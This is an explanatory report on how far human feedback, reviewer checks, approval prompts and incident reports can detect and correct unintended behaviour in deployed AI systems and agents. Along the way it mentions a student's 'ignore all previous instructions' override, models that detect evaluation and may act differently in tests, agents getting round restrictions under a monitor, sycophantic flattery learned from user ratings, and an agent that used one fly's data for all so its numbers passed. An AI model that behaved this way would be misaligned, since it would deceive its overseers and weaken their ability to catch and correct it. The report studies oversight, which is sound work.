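# Whether human feedback keeps deployed AI systems behaving as intended

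## What it means to check a deployed AI system by human feedback

Human feedback on a deployed AI system is any human judgement of its behaviour that reaches a person or process able to change the system or stop an action. A user who marks a chatbot's answer as bad gives feedback, and so does a programmer who refuses to let a coding assistant delete a folder. A customer who notices a wrong answer but just closes the window usually does not, because the judgement reaches no such person or process. AI developers, and organisations that build products on their models, use this feedback to learn whether a deployed system behaves as they intended.

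The systems in this report run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to text with text. A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools and interface, in use by real users. A system that uses its tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing files, is an agent. The difference between model and system matters because developers mostly write rules for the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its own rulebook, says that the rules cover the model but not the rest of the product, such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

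### Intended by whom

A system behaves as intended when it follows the developer's published rules, the deploying organisation's policy and the user's instructions, taken together. An output or action that goes against them is a departure.

The three sometimes conflict. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of an algebra tutor run by a company that has instructed the model to offer hints and never the full solution. A student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve a problem step by step. OpenAI says the model should give a hint, and that solving the problem would be a violation, because the tutoring company's instruction outranks the student's.

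That verdict rests on a ranking of rules and instructions. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then rules that it can vary by product, then the deploying organisation's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of defaults that context can override even without an explicit instruction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a looser order. *Claude's Constitution* names Anthropic, the deploying organisations ("operators") and users as the parties whose instructions count, and gives them trust in roughly that order, though users keep some entitlements that operators cannot take away.

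A ranking settles what the tutor should do, but it does not make the student's feedback a reliable guide to whether the tutor did it. If he presses thumbs-down on the hint, he truthfully reports his dissatisfaction, even though the tutor behaved as intended. He might have pressed thumbs-up if the model had given in and broken the rule. He may not know that the rule exists, since OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of the deploying organisation's instructions. The organisation knows the rule, but Anthropic observes that such organisations often don't follow conversations as they happen.

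Published rules help somewhat, because anyone can check whether an odd behaviour is, in OpenAI's phrase, "a bug or a feature". The rules also change, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October revision added a section against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of its current models, so it already expects some of the departures that users report.

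Departures from intended behavior also differ in how likely anyone is to complain about them. A model can misunderstand the task, as when a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. It can understand the task and get it wrong, as when it gives an incorrect medication dose. It can also follow an instruction that it should have refused. The user then gets what they asked for, so any complaint has to come from someone else.

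### Why testing before release leaves a gap

Developers test models extensively before releasing them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish this testing, which takes place mostly in controlled environments, from monitoring after release, which they define as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. They derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. Functionality monitoring corresponds to this report's question. It measures a system's functions, capabilities and features to ensure, for example, that the system "continues to work as intended". They put the collection of user feedback in a different category, "human factors", along with other measurements of how people and systems interact.

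One reason to monitor a deployed system is that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system, which leaves the developer unsure whether a failure is a real defect or an accident of sampling. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents answering questions from a standard test set took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and in which inconsistency predicted failure. Overall scores can be much steadier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) mentions a study that found a median standard deviation of only 1.2% on a benchmark of software repairs. But users see results on individual cases, which can still vary a lot when the average is steady.

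Suppose a request makes the system depart from its intended behavior once in a thousand runs. A tester who tries the request a hundred times has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing the fault at least once. If a million users each make the same request once, about a thousand of them will encounter it.

The other reason is that testers do not ask what users ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests for safety testing, with 9,089 real queries from a log of chatbot conversations, and found that they differed measurably. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because collections of attacks are supposed to look unlike ordinary use. The paper claims only that they do not represent ordinary traffic, and they might still resemble what real attackers send. OpenAI makes the more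 general point that real use includes many rare situations that appear only at scale and that no training process can cover. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests.

Better tests can narrow the gap between testing and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes simulating real use so that evaluators don't have to think of every failure in advance. It also proposes that developers state before release how often they expect misbehaviour. Agents are the hardest to simulate, because a faithful simulation may have to recreate the files and accounts the agent would change. Checking the developers' forecast still requires someone to count how often the system misbehaves after release.

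### The forms of feedback, from first trial to incident

Experts who try a new version by hand make the earliest human judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experienced staff who spend significant time with each new model before launch, looking for problems that automated tests might miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. These testers know the rules far better than the student in the algebra class, but there are few of them, so they can hold only a limited number of conversations.

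The next check is an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test involves real users with real requests, but it measures which version they like better. It is therefore poor at detecting sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, because users may well prefer the sycophantic version.

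After general release, users can give explicit feedback by rating answers, choosing between them, or sending reports through dedicated tools. A thumbs-down is easy to give and count, but on its own it doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude, slow, or correct but unwelcome.

Users also reveal their opinion without pressing a rating button, by writing "no, I meant the other file" or by thanking the system and moving on. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) named such signs of approval or complaint "naturally occurring feedback" and reports a method that extracted more than 170,000 of them from conversations between people and models. They are more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because users often state what was wrong when they correct the system. It is less clear whether developers can train on them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User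 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Without waiting for users to react, an organisation that deploys an AI system can have staff read a sample of outputs and compare them with its policy, which most users don't have in front of them. Coverage is the share of a system's uses, or of the kinds of situation it meets, that are checked. The catch rate is the share of departures from the policy that reviewers stop or flag, out of those they are shown. An organisation that reads a random 1% of its conversations and catches 90% of the departures in them has found 0.9% of all departures. Privacy limits coverage, since logs may hold personal data, and Rao and colleagues list the pace of technological change as another barrier. They also report that practitioners often have no reliable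 reference answer against which to judge an output, which limits the catch rate. Some organisations supplement staff review with an AI judge, a model that scores or compares the outputs or actions of an AI system. Its score becomes human feedback only where a person looks at the case and judges it.

A person can check an AI agent's action before it runs through an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse that action. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to clean up his email. The compliant assistant proposes to show him the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them as he had asked, then waits for his consent. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because frequent confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. That habit is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept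 an automated system's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

The last kind of feedback is incident reports, which are accounts of harm or near-harm that users, staff, journalists or outside researchers file after the event. In *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want to combine these reports with information on how organisations integrate and use models, so that investigators can trace an effect back to its cause. Present arrangements fall short of this. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

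### Detecting, stopping, training

These forms of feedback serve three uses, and a form that suits one may be of little help with another.

Detection means finding out that a system departs from its intended behaviour. Even if ten thousand people encounter the same fault, one clear report may be enough to detect it, provided that someone reads it. Detection does not always need human feedback. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

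Stopping an action leaves much less room for error, because the judgement has to be right in the particular case and arrive in time. A thumbs-down given after an agent has deleted an archive is too late to prevent the deletion. Most bad actions that are stopped are therefore stopped at the approval prompt, and if reviewers catch 90% of bad actions, one in ten still goes ahead.

In training, the feedback becomes part of a reward signal, a score used to make higher-scoring responses more likely. As OpenAI explains it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them by a weighted set of signals (whether the answer is correct, safe, in line with the rules, liked by users), and an update shifts the model towards the responses that scored well. Any single rating has little effect, and the result depends on whether the ratings favour the intended behaviour overall. If users like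 some departure from that behaviour, more ratings will only teach the departure more thoroughly. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Four steps from a departure to its correction

Whether feedback leads to a correction depends on a chain of events. Someone has to see the departure. That person has to recognise it as one, then report it to somebody who can act. Finally the response has to bring the system closer to the intended behaviour. Write the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, as a probability, and the chance that a departure gets all the way through is their product. With values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8:

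0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04

Suppose a deployed AI system departs from its intended behaviour a hundred times. People see fifty of these cases, recognise twenty-five as departures and report five, and the developer corrects four. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and the four steps are just a way of keeping count.

None of the four values looks disastrous, yet together they leave 96 of every 100 departures uncorrected. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the other three could not raise it above 0.2. If the developer perfected its response to reports, raising that factor from 0.8 to 1, the product would rise from 0.04 to 0.05, whereas doubling the rate of reporting would raise it to 0.08.

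The calculation treats each departure as a separate event, which is right for a single irreversible action by an agent but underestimates the chance of correcting a fault that recurs. If a hundred users meet the same fault, each with the 0.05 chance of seeing, recognising and reporting it that the first three factors give, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If one report is enough to trigger a response, the chance of a correction rises to about 80%.

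That more optimistic figure assumes that the hundred users miss the fault independently, but often they don't. The fault may be a false statement that sounds right to anyone without medical training, a flattering answer that most people enjoy, or a breach of a policy that no user has ever seen. In these cases, the reason the first user stays silent also applies to the other ninety-nine, so having more users raises the chance of a report very little.

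## Four views of how far human feedback can be relied on

AI companies and researchers disagree about how much of this checking people can do. Some hold that ordinary use reveals faults and lets developers correct them quickly. Others want people to set the standards and step in at important points, while automated checks handle the volume. Pessimists think that people are too easily pleased, too easily tired and too slow for developers to rely much on their feedback. Researchers who study the job of oversight think it can work, provided the overseer has knowledge, time, power to act and a well-designed task. Most of the people quoted below hold parts of several of these views.

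### Learning from real use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes what the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next.

The argument for this starts from the fact that nobody can predict from theory alone everything that will go wrong with an AI system. OpenAI learned this after giving outside developers access to its early models for about two years. Misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and it found limitations in existing tests. The company concluded that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

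The argument also depends on AI progress being gradual. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. That expectation influenced its decision to initially withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the faults of today's system should resemble those of the next one, and people discover them while the damage they can do is still limited. If progress comes in jumps, the lessons from one system may not apply to the next.

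*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, argues that users can report faults to the developer cheaply and on a large scale. Audits and risk assessments cost too much to run continuously, whereas users are there whenever the system is running. Their feedback also comes with its context, and it may represent users as a whole better than the judgements of trained annotators do.

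Frik and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools do not achieve all this. They examined 32 products that ask for feedback on generative AI. Common faults included feedback forms that were hard to find, unclear wording, and too little thought for what users would get out of responding. Representative feedback is also hard to get. They cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average ratings hid the preferences of minority groups.

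The last premise is that a developer who learns of a fault can act on it soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways while staff had limited access to it. None of the existing pre-release tests had captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that better results on the new tests went together with safer behaviour in actual use.

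This is good evidence that using a system reveals problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence about feedback from the public, because the users were a small, closely watched group inside the company, and OpenAI itself judged whether its repair had worked.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, attacks the premise of gradual progress. He thinks there are important "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. Since AI capabilities are growing exponentially, he argues, a developer who waits for impacts it can already observe will respond too late. To see why, suppose that the harm from some fault doubles every four months and that a correction takes eight months to arrive. By then the harm is four times what it was when the developer noticed it. (The figures are invented.)

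OpenAI concedes part of this. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. For riskier models, it is prepared to limit access to trusted users or constrained environments. This reduces the danger of learning too late, but it does so by making the early users fewer and more alike. Their feedback then loses some of the breadth that Frik and colleagues value it for.

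### Stepping in instead of approving everything

In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked its user by default to approve each action. That is manageable for a short task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated prompts become a nuisance and users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

Anthropic would rather have people make fewer, larger decisions. A user can decide in advance which actions the agent may always take, which need approval and which it may never take. For example, he might let it read his calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. Claude Code also has a "Plan Mode", in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent starts. The user can still interrupt the agent after that.

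Records of how people use agents lend this some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each action.

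The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a departure from intended behavior. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, the largest group (32%) involved people supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, people found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in some other cases they had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. A count of interruptions also leaves out bad actions that nobody interrupted.

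If users check less, the agent and automated checks have to make up for it. Anthropic trains the agent to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code stops to ask a question over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, though Anthropic admits that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites a study in which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while "auto mode", an automated check that is now the default on several Claude Code plans, blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the other 11% still got through.

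OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. A long-running agent can take actions that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would never have approved, so approving actions one at a time is not enough. The company built a monitor that follows the entire sequence. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the agent should continue.

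Anthropic concludes that requiring a human to approve every action an agent takes would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into ways of intervening and much less into what the user needs to know and see. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

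Anthropic doesn't really dispute this. It asks product developers for tools that reliably show users what agents are doing, and Plan Mode is one attempt. Anthropic has no settled answer yet for agents that hand parts of a job to other agents working in parallel, where the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow. It also warns that most of its evidence comes from software, which is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code and see if it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it. So Anthropic's case is strongest for programmers, and an insurance clerk supervising an agent may not develop the same instinct for when to step in.

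### The case against relying on people

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the pessimistic view. It examines a common method of using people's preferences to shape a model's behaviour before release. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

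Casper and colleagues separated problems that better practice could solve from those they considered fundamental to the method. They considered mistakes people make from haste or inattention solvable. They judged two other problems fundamental: people cannot evaluate answers well on tasks that are too hard for them, and a model can mislead people into approving a bad answer.

A little mathematics shows why collecting more feedback does not help with errors of this kind. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and developers commonly fit the scores so that

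P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people prefer a flattering but false answer to a plain and true one 60% of the time. The scores that best fit their ratings put the flattering answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With ten times as many ratings, the developer could measure that gap more precisely, but the false answer would still score higher. This is because averaging over many people removes their random errors but not the errors they share.

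The same reasoning applies after release if a developer trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o update.

Reviewers whose judgments are not used as a reward signal have a different weakness, which is that they get tired. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) favours human oversight but notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its overseer grows complacent. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 500 actions, it is hard for a person checking them all to stay alert through the 499 good ones, on average, for each bad one.

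Even an alert reviewer may be unable to follow what the system is doing. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer this simple question. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and someone supervising live would have to keep up as the agents worked.

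The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim in *On Monitorability of AI* (2024). He argues that monitoring cannot reliably predict some capabilities of advanced AI systems before they appear, because the systems are unpredictable, human comprehension is limited and some behaviours emerge without warning. If he is right, reviewers cannot be told to watch for a behaviour that nobody yet knows the system is capable of. But his argument is about predicting what future systems will be able to do, so it doesn't show that people can't recognise a wrong refund or a deleted folder when they see one. Most checking of deployed systems is of this simpler kind.

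One objection to the pessimists is that people can use AI to help them judge a model's answers. OpenAI reports that critiques written by AI have helped people notice flaws in those answers, and it looks for safety methods that improve as models become more capable. If the critic improves along with the system it criticises, human reviewers might always be able to judge that system's answers.

A pessimist can answer that the critic is also a model and may be wrong or misleading, and that a person who could not judge the original answer may be no better at judging the critique. OpenAI itself says it is "not yet proven" that increased intelligence can help align systems more intelligent than people. However, Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine human feedback with other safeguards rather than give it up. Their argument counts against relying on human feedback alone, which fewer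 people do than the debate might suggest.

### Oversight under the right conditions

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar for researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and related fields. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They consider it effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

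Their account of what an overseer needs begins with monitoring, which they treat as detecting signals. The relevant information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Noticing it depends on the design of the screen as well as on attention and training. To step in, the overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable action must be feasible with an acceptable amount of time, effort and money.

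One of their examples is software that checks brain scans for bleeding, highlighting suspect regions and giving a probability. A radiologist who sees only the probability lacks information, and one who spots a mistake but isn't allowed to override the software lacks authority. A hospital that demands faster reports may leave radiologists no time to use either. These problems need different remedies, and telling the radiologist to be more careful would fix none of them.

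The framework also spreads oversight over several people and timescales. The radiologist corrects a single report. A system designer watches for a decline in performance over many reports and may retrain the software, while a compliance officer can order retraining in response to patients' complaints. This partly answers the objection that people are too slow, since only the radiologist has to keep pace with the system.

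Sterz and colleagues, in an older account, focus more on the overseer as a person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises their account as four requirements that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away), and the intention to do the job properly.

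Faas and colleagues think the last of these depends on how the work is designed. They held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or focused on borderline cases. The workshops recorded what overseers found useful and satisfying, which is not yet evidence that these approaches would help them catch more errors.

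Oversight did work in one case at the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited. Its researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute the averages for each fly and then average across the group. When the researchers reviewed the procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for all the others. The averages happened to be close, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin, and a check of the output alone would have missed the error. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

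The people who caught this evaluated agents for a living, and they had expert knowledge, a record of what the agent had done, and time to study it. An ordinary biologist using the agent to save time would have had less reason to check, and if she had checked every time, the agent would have saved her very little.

This view is also part of European Union law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

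Ben Green, a critic of such requirements, gives the main reason for doubt. He argued in 2022, according to Gaube and colleagues, that people may be incapable of the oversight a rule demands, and that an overseer's presence can then create an illusion of control. The overseer may end up taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

Gaube and colleagues accept the danger. They argue that organisations should measure whether oversight works instead of assuming it does, and that some systems, especially those made up of many agents, may need limits built in before deployment because nobody can oversee them in real time. They leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight is impossible.

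Another problem with this view is that no failure of oversight can count against it if its supporters attribute every failure to a missing condition. Testing the view requires naming the conditions in advance, providing them to some overseers but not others, and comparing how often each group catches problems.

### Where the views fit together

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. For the same product, a company could learn from users' reports, use automated checks for routine actions, and give trained staff time to review difficult cases. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a user who stops an agent is overseeing it in real time, and a developer who retrains a model after many complaints is overseeing the system as a whole. Anthropic agrees with Passi and Singh that putting a human in the approval chain is not enough, and that users should have a better view of what agents do.

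The usual way to combine these views is to layer several checks. OpenAI compares its own practice to aerospace and nuclear power, where several defences would all have to fail before an accident happens. If three checks each miss 20% of departures independently, all three miss the same departure in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they miss exactly the same departures, the figure stays at 20%. Layering is therefore a good answer to the pessimists only where the layers fail for different reasons, but users, reviewers and AI judges trained on human preferences might all like the same smooth, confident and mistaken answer.

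Some of the conflicts are real. Passi and Singh want deliberate points of friction where users can inspect and halt an agent's work, while Anthropic has been removing approval steps that it thinks people no longer read. Both could be right about different steps, but a designer still has to decide which ones to keep. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people lose expertise when AI does the work for them. If so, automating routine cases may gradually weaken the skills people need to step in on the important ones.

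### The questions of fact that divide them

Learning from real use depends on whether users notice and report departures from intended behaviour, including departures they enjoy. Even if they do, training on their feedback may only bring a system closer to what users like, rather than to its intended behaviour.

The pessimists and the researchers who study oversight disagree mainly about what share of wrong outputs and harmful actions reviewers stop, and how much that share rises when reviewers have knowledge, time and authority. If it rises a lot, the pessimists have mostly been describing badly designed jobs, but if it hardly changes, better job design will not make human review reliable.

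A high catch rate is of limited use if reviewers see only a tiny share of what needs checking, so it also matters whether organisations deploy new applications and agents faster than people can check them. Anthropic's approach accepts that people cannot look at everything, which means its success depends on the automated checks, and in particular on whether AI judges catch the departures from intended behaviour that people miss or overlook the same ones.

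The European approach also raises the question of whether a law that requires an organisation to appoint an overseer ensures that the overseer has the training, time and authority to stop the system.

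## Whether users notice and report unintended behaviour

Users see far more of a deployed system's behaviour than its developer does. How much this helps the developer depends on how often users report the unintended behaviour they see, and on whether those reports reach someone who can act on them.

### The route from a user to a developer

When a ChatGPT user presses thumbs-down, the rating goes to the company that built both the product and the model. Other feedback routes involve more parties. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the hosts that make a model available, the application providers that build products on it, the people and organisations that use those products, and the people affected by that use. Each group knows only part of what the system does.

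Suppose a recruitment firm screens applicants with a tool from a software company, which built it on another company's model. The firm's policy forbids penalising career gaps, but the tool marks an applicant down for one. She may not know that software read her application. The recruiter sees a ranked list with her name near the bottom and has no obvious reason to object. If he does complain to the software company, the model's developer learns of it only if that company passes the complaint on.

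Rao and colleagues heard about this gap in their workshops and also found it in the literature. They cite the 2024 edition of an index that rates model developers on transparency. According to the index, developers don't know how people use their models unless the deploying organisation learns this, through monitoring or from its customers, and tells them. Privacy commitments to business customers may prevent it from sharing that information. Some employees also use AI services at work through personal accounts, so their employer doesn't know which systems to ask about.

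### Tools that users cannot find or understand

Even the quickest way to report a problem requires the user to find the feedback button. Frik and colleagues, from eBay and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, looked at 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight offered no way to give feedback on those features. They compared the other 32, then had 24 experts on eBay's staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, rate the feedback tools of 12 products. Each expert scored three products on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find the tool.

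Some products hid the feedback button until the user hovered over the answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. Others accepted feedback on the website but not on the mobile version. Where users could pick a reason from a list, the options included "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal". The experts had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

These lists always covered ordinary quality problems such as relevance, accuracy and tone. They only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some developers put these options a level further down. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps and more reading than reporting anything else. Trivial complaints were therefore often easier to report than serious ones.

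The researchers next prototyped a better tool and tested it with 13 American buyers and sellers. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined running into a given problem, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and showed how they would report it to eBay. Participants given an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When the problem seemed more serious, some skipped the buttons, which they saw as just a vote, and searched the menus for a way to report it. Some wanted to complain to the chatbot itself. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs-down applied to the latest answer or to the whole feature. They doubted that they or other users could recognise a legal, copyright or privacy violation, and some doubted that anyone at the company would read their reports.

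Frik and colleagues recommend putting clearly visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, with a separate "Report a problem" option for people who think a thumbs-down isn't serious enough. This seems sensible, but the study can't show how many more reports it would produce. The researchers told participants what had gone wrong, so the study didn't test whether they would notice it themselves. Participants also knew that someone was watching them and wanted their feedback, and each received $50 for an interview. In ordinary use, a person who can't find the button may give up after a few seconds.

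### How many users respond, and who they are

Google's internal coding assistant, Cider Chat, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed how 372 of the company's developers used it over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with a total of about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two developers.

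This figure alone may overstate users' indifference, since most answers may have given them nothing to report. But Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative in tone and 1% positive, so developers expressed an opinion in some 2,900 turns. Even then, they rated the answer only 32 times, or in about 1% of those turns.

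Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the messages themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases, and in 85% of those the model had labelled negative. A negative message also doesn't always mean that the system departed from its intended behaviour, because the user may have changed his mind. Even so, errors of this size could not explain a gap of nearly a hundredfold. A more serious limitation is that the users were professional programmers using their employer's tool, and the public may behave differently.

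The developer can't use the complaints in the messages until someone looks for them. Google's researchers had to run every message through a model, then run some again because the model had misclassified pasted error messages as anger. Asking users directly avoids this work, but Liu and colleagues note that it can disrupt what users are doing. A participant in a NIST workshop told Rao and colleagues that pop-up surveys are likely to be ignored "or to only be responded to by people who are unhappy".

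That is one expert's impression, not a measurement, but the messages at Google fit it fairly well, with about seven negative ones for every positive one. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because users often have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, whereas praise gets them nothing. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people giving feedback to chatbots, cites research that describes thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards simply accepting or rejecting an answer.

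If mainly unhappy people respond, their answers can still show that a fault exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many contented users each complaint stands for. The answers also leave out people who have stopped using the product. Developers at Google whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). Any who left out of frustration would also have stopped reporting faults.

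### What large numbers of users can do

A low reporting rate may not matter if many people encounter the same fault. If each occurrence has a 5% chance of being reported, as in the earlier example, a single occurrence will probably go unreported, but the chance of at least one report rises to 95% after 59 independent occurrences and about 99.4% after 100 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

If users report a fault at the rate Google's developers rated answers, 0.6%, the chance of at least one report after 100 occurrences falls to about 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 500 occurrences. The 0.6% rate is cautious, because people probably rate faulty answers more often than average ones. A product with millions of users could reach 500 occurrences in an hour. A hospital department that sends its assistant 20 requests a day, and meets the fault in one request out of 50, would need almost three and a half years. User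 reports therefore work much better for finding faults in popular products than in specialised ones, even though a fault in a specialised product may do more harm.

Programmers are well placed to notice faults quickly, because they can run the code. One developer responded to a failure in his next message with "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", which Nam and colleagues classified as extremely negative. Unless he also pressed thumbs-down, Google could learn of the failure only by searching its logs.

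### What large numbers cannot do

The calculation assumes that every occurrence has the same chance of a report, whatever the fault. Suppose instead that half of all faults are obvious, with a 10% chance of a report each time, and that users never report the other half. The average is still 5%. But the chance that a given fault has produced a report after 100 occurrences is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 50%

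After a million occurrences it is still 50%. If no one has complained by then, the developer can be confident that the system has no common fault of the obvious kind, but has learned nothing about whether it has a fault of the other kind.

Users don't report some faults because they enjoy them, as can happen with flattery like ChatGPT's after the GPT-4o update, and others because they don't recognise them. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how people see an answer, not whether it is correct, so a user might be annoyed by a correct answer he doesn't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. One developer thanked Cider Chat because its suggestion "fixed the build error". He could see that the error was gone, but a program that builds successfully can still contain a security hole.

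Harm to third parties is hard to report for another reason, which is that the person harmed may never use the system. The applicant rejected by the recruitment tool has no thumbs-down button. Even if she had one, a single rejection might look reasonable, and the bias might show up only when somebody compared thousands of them. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one case.

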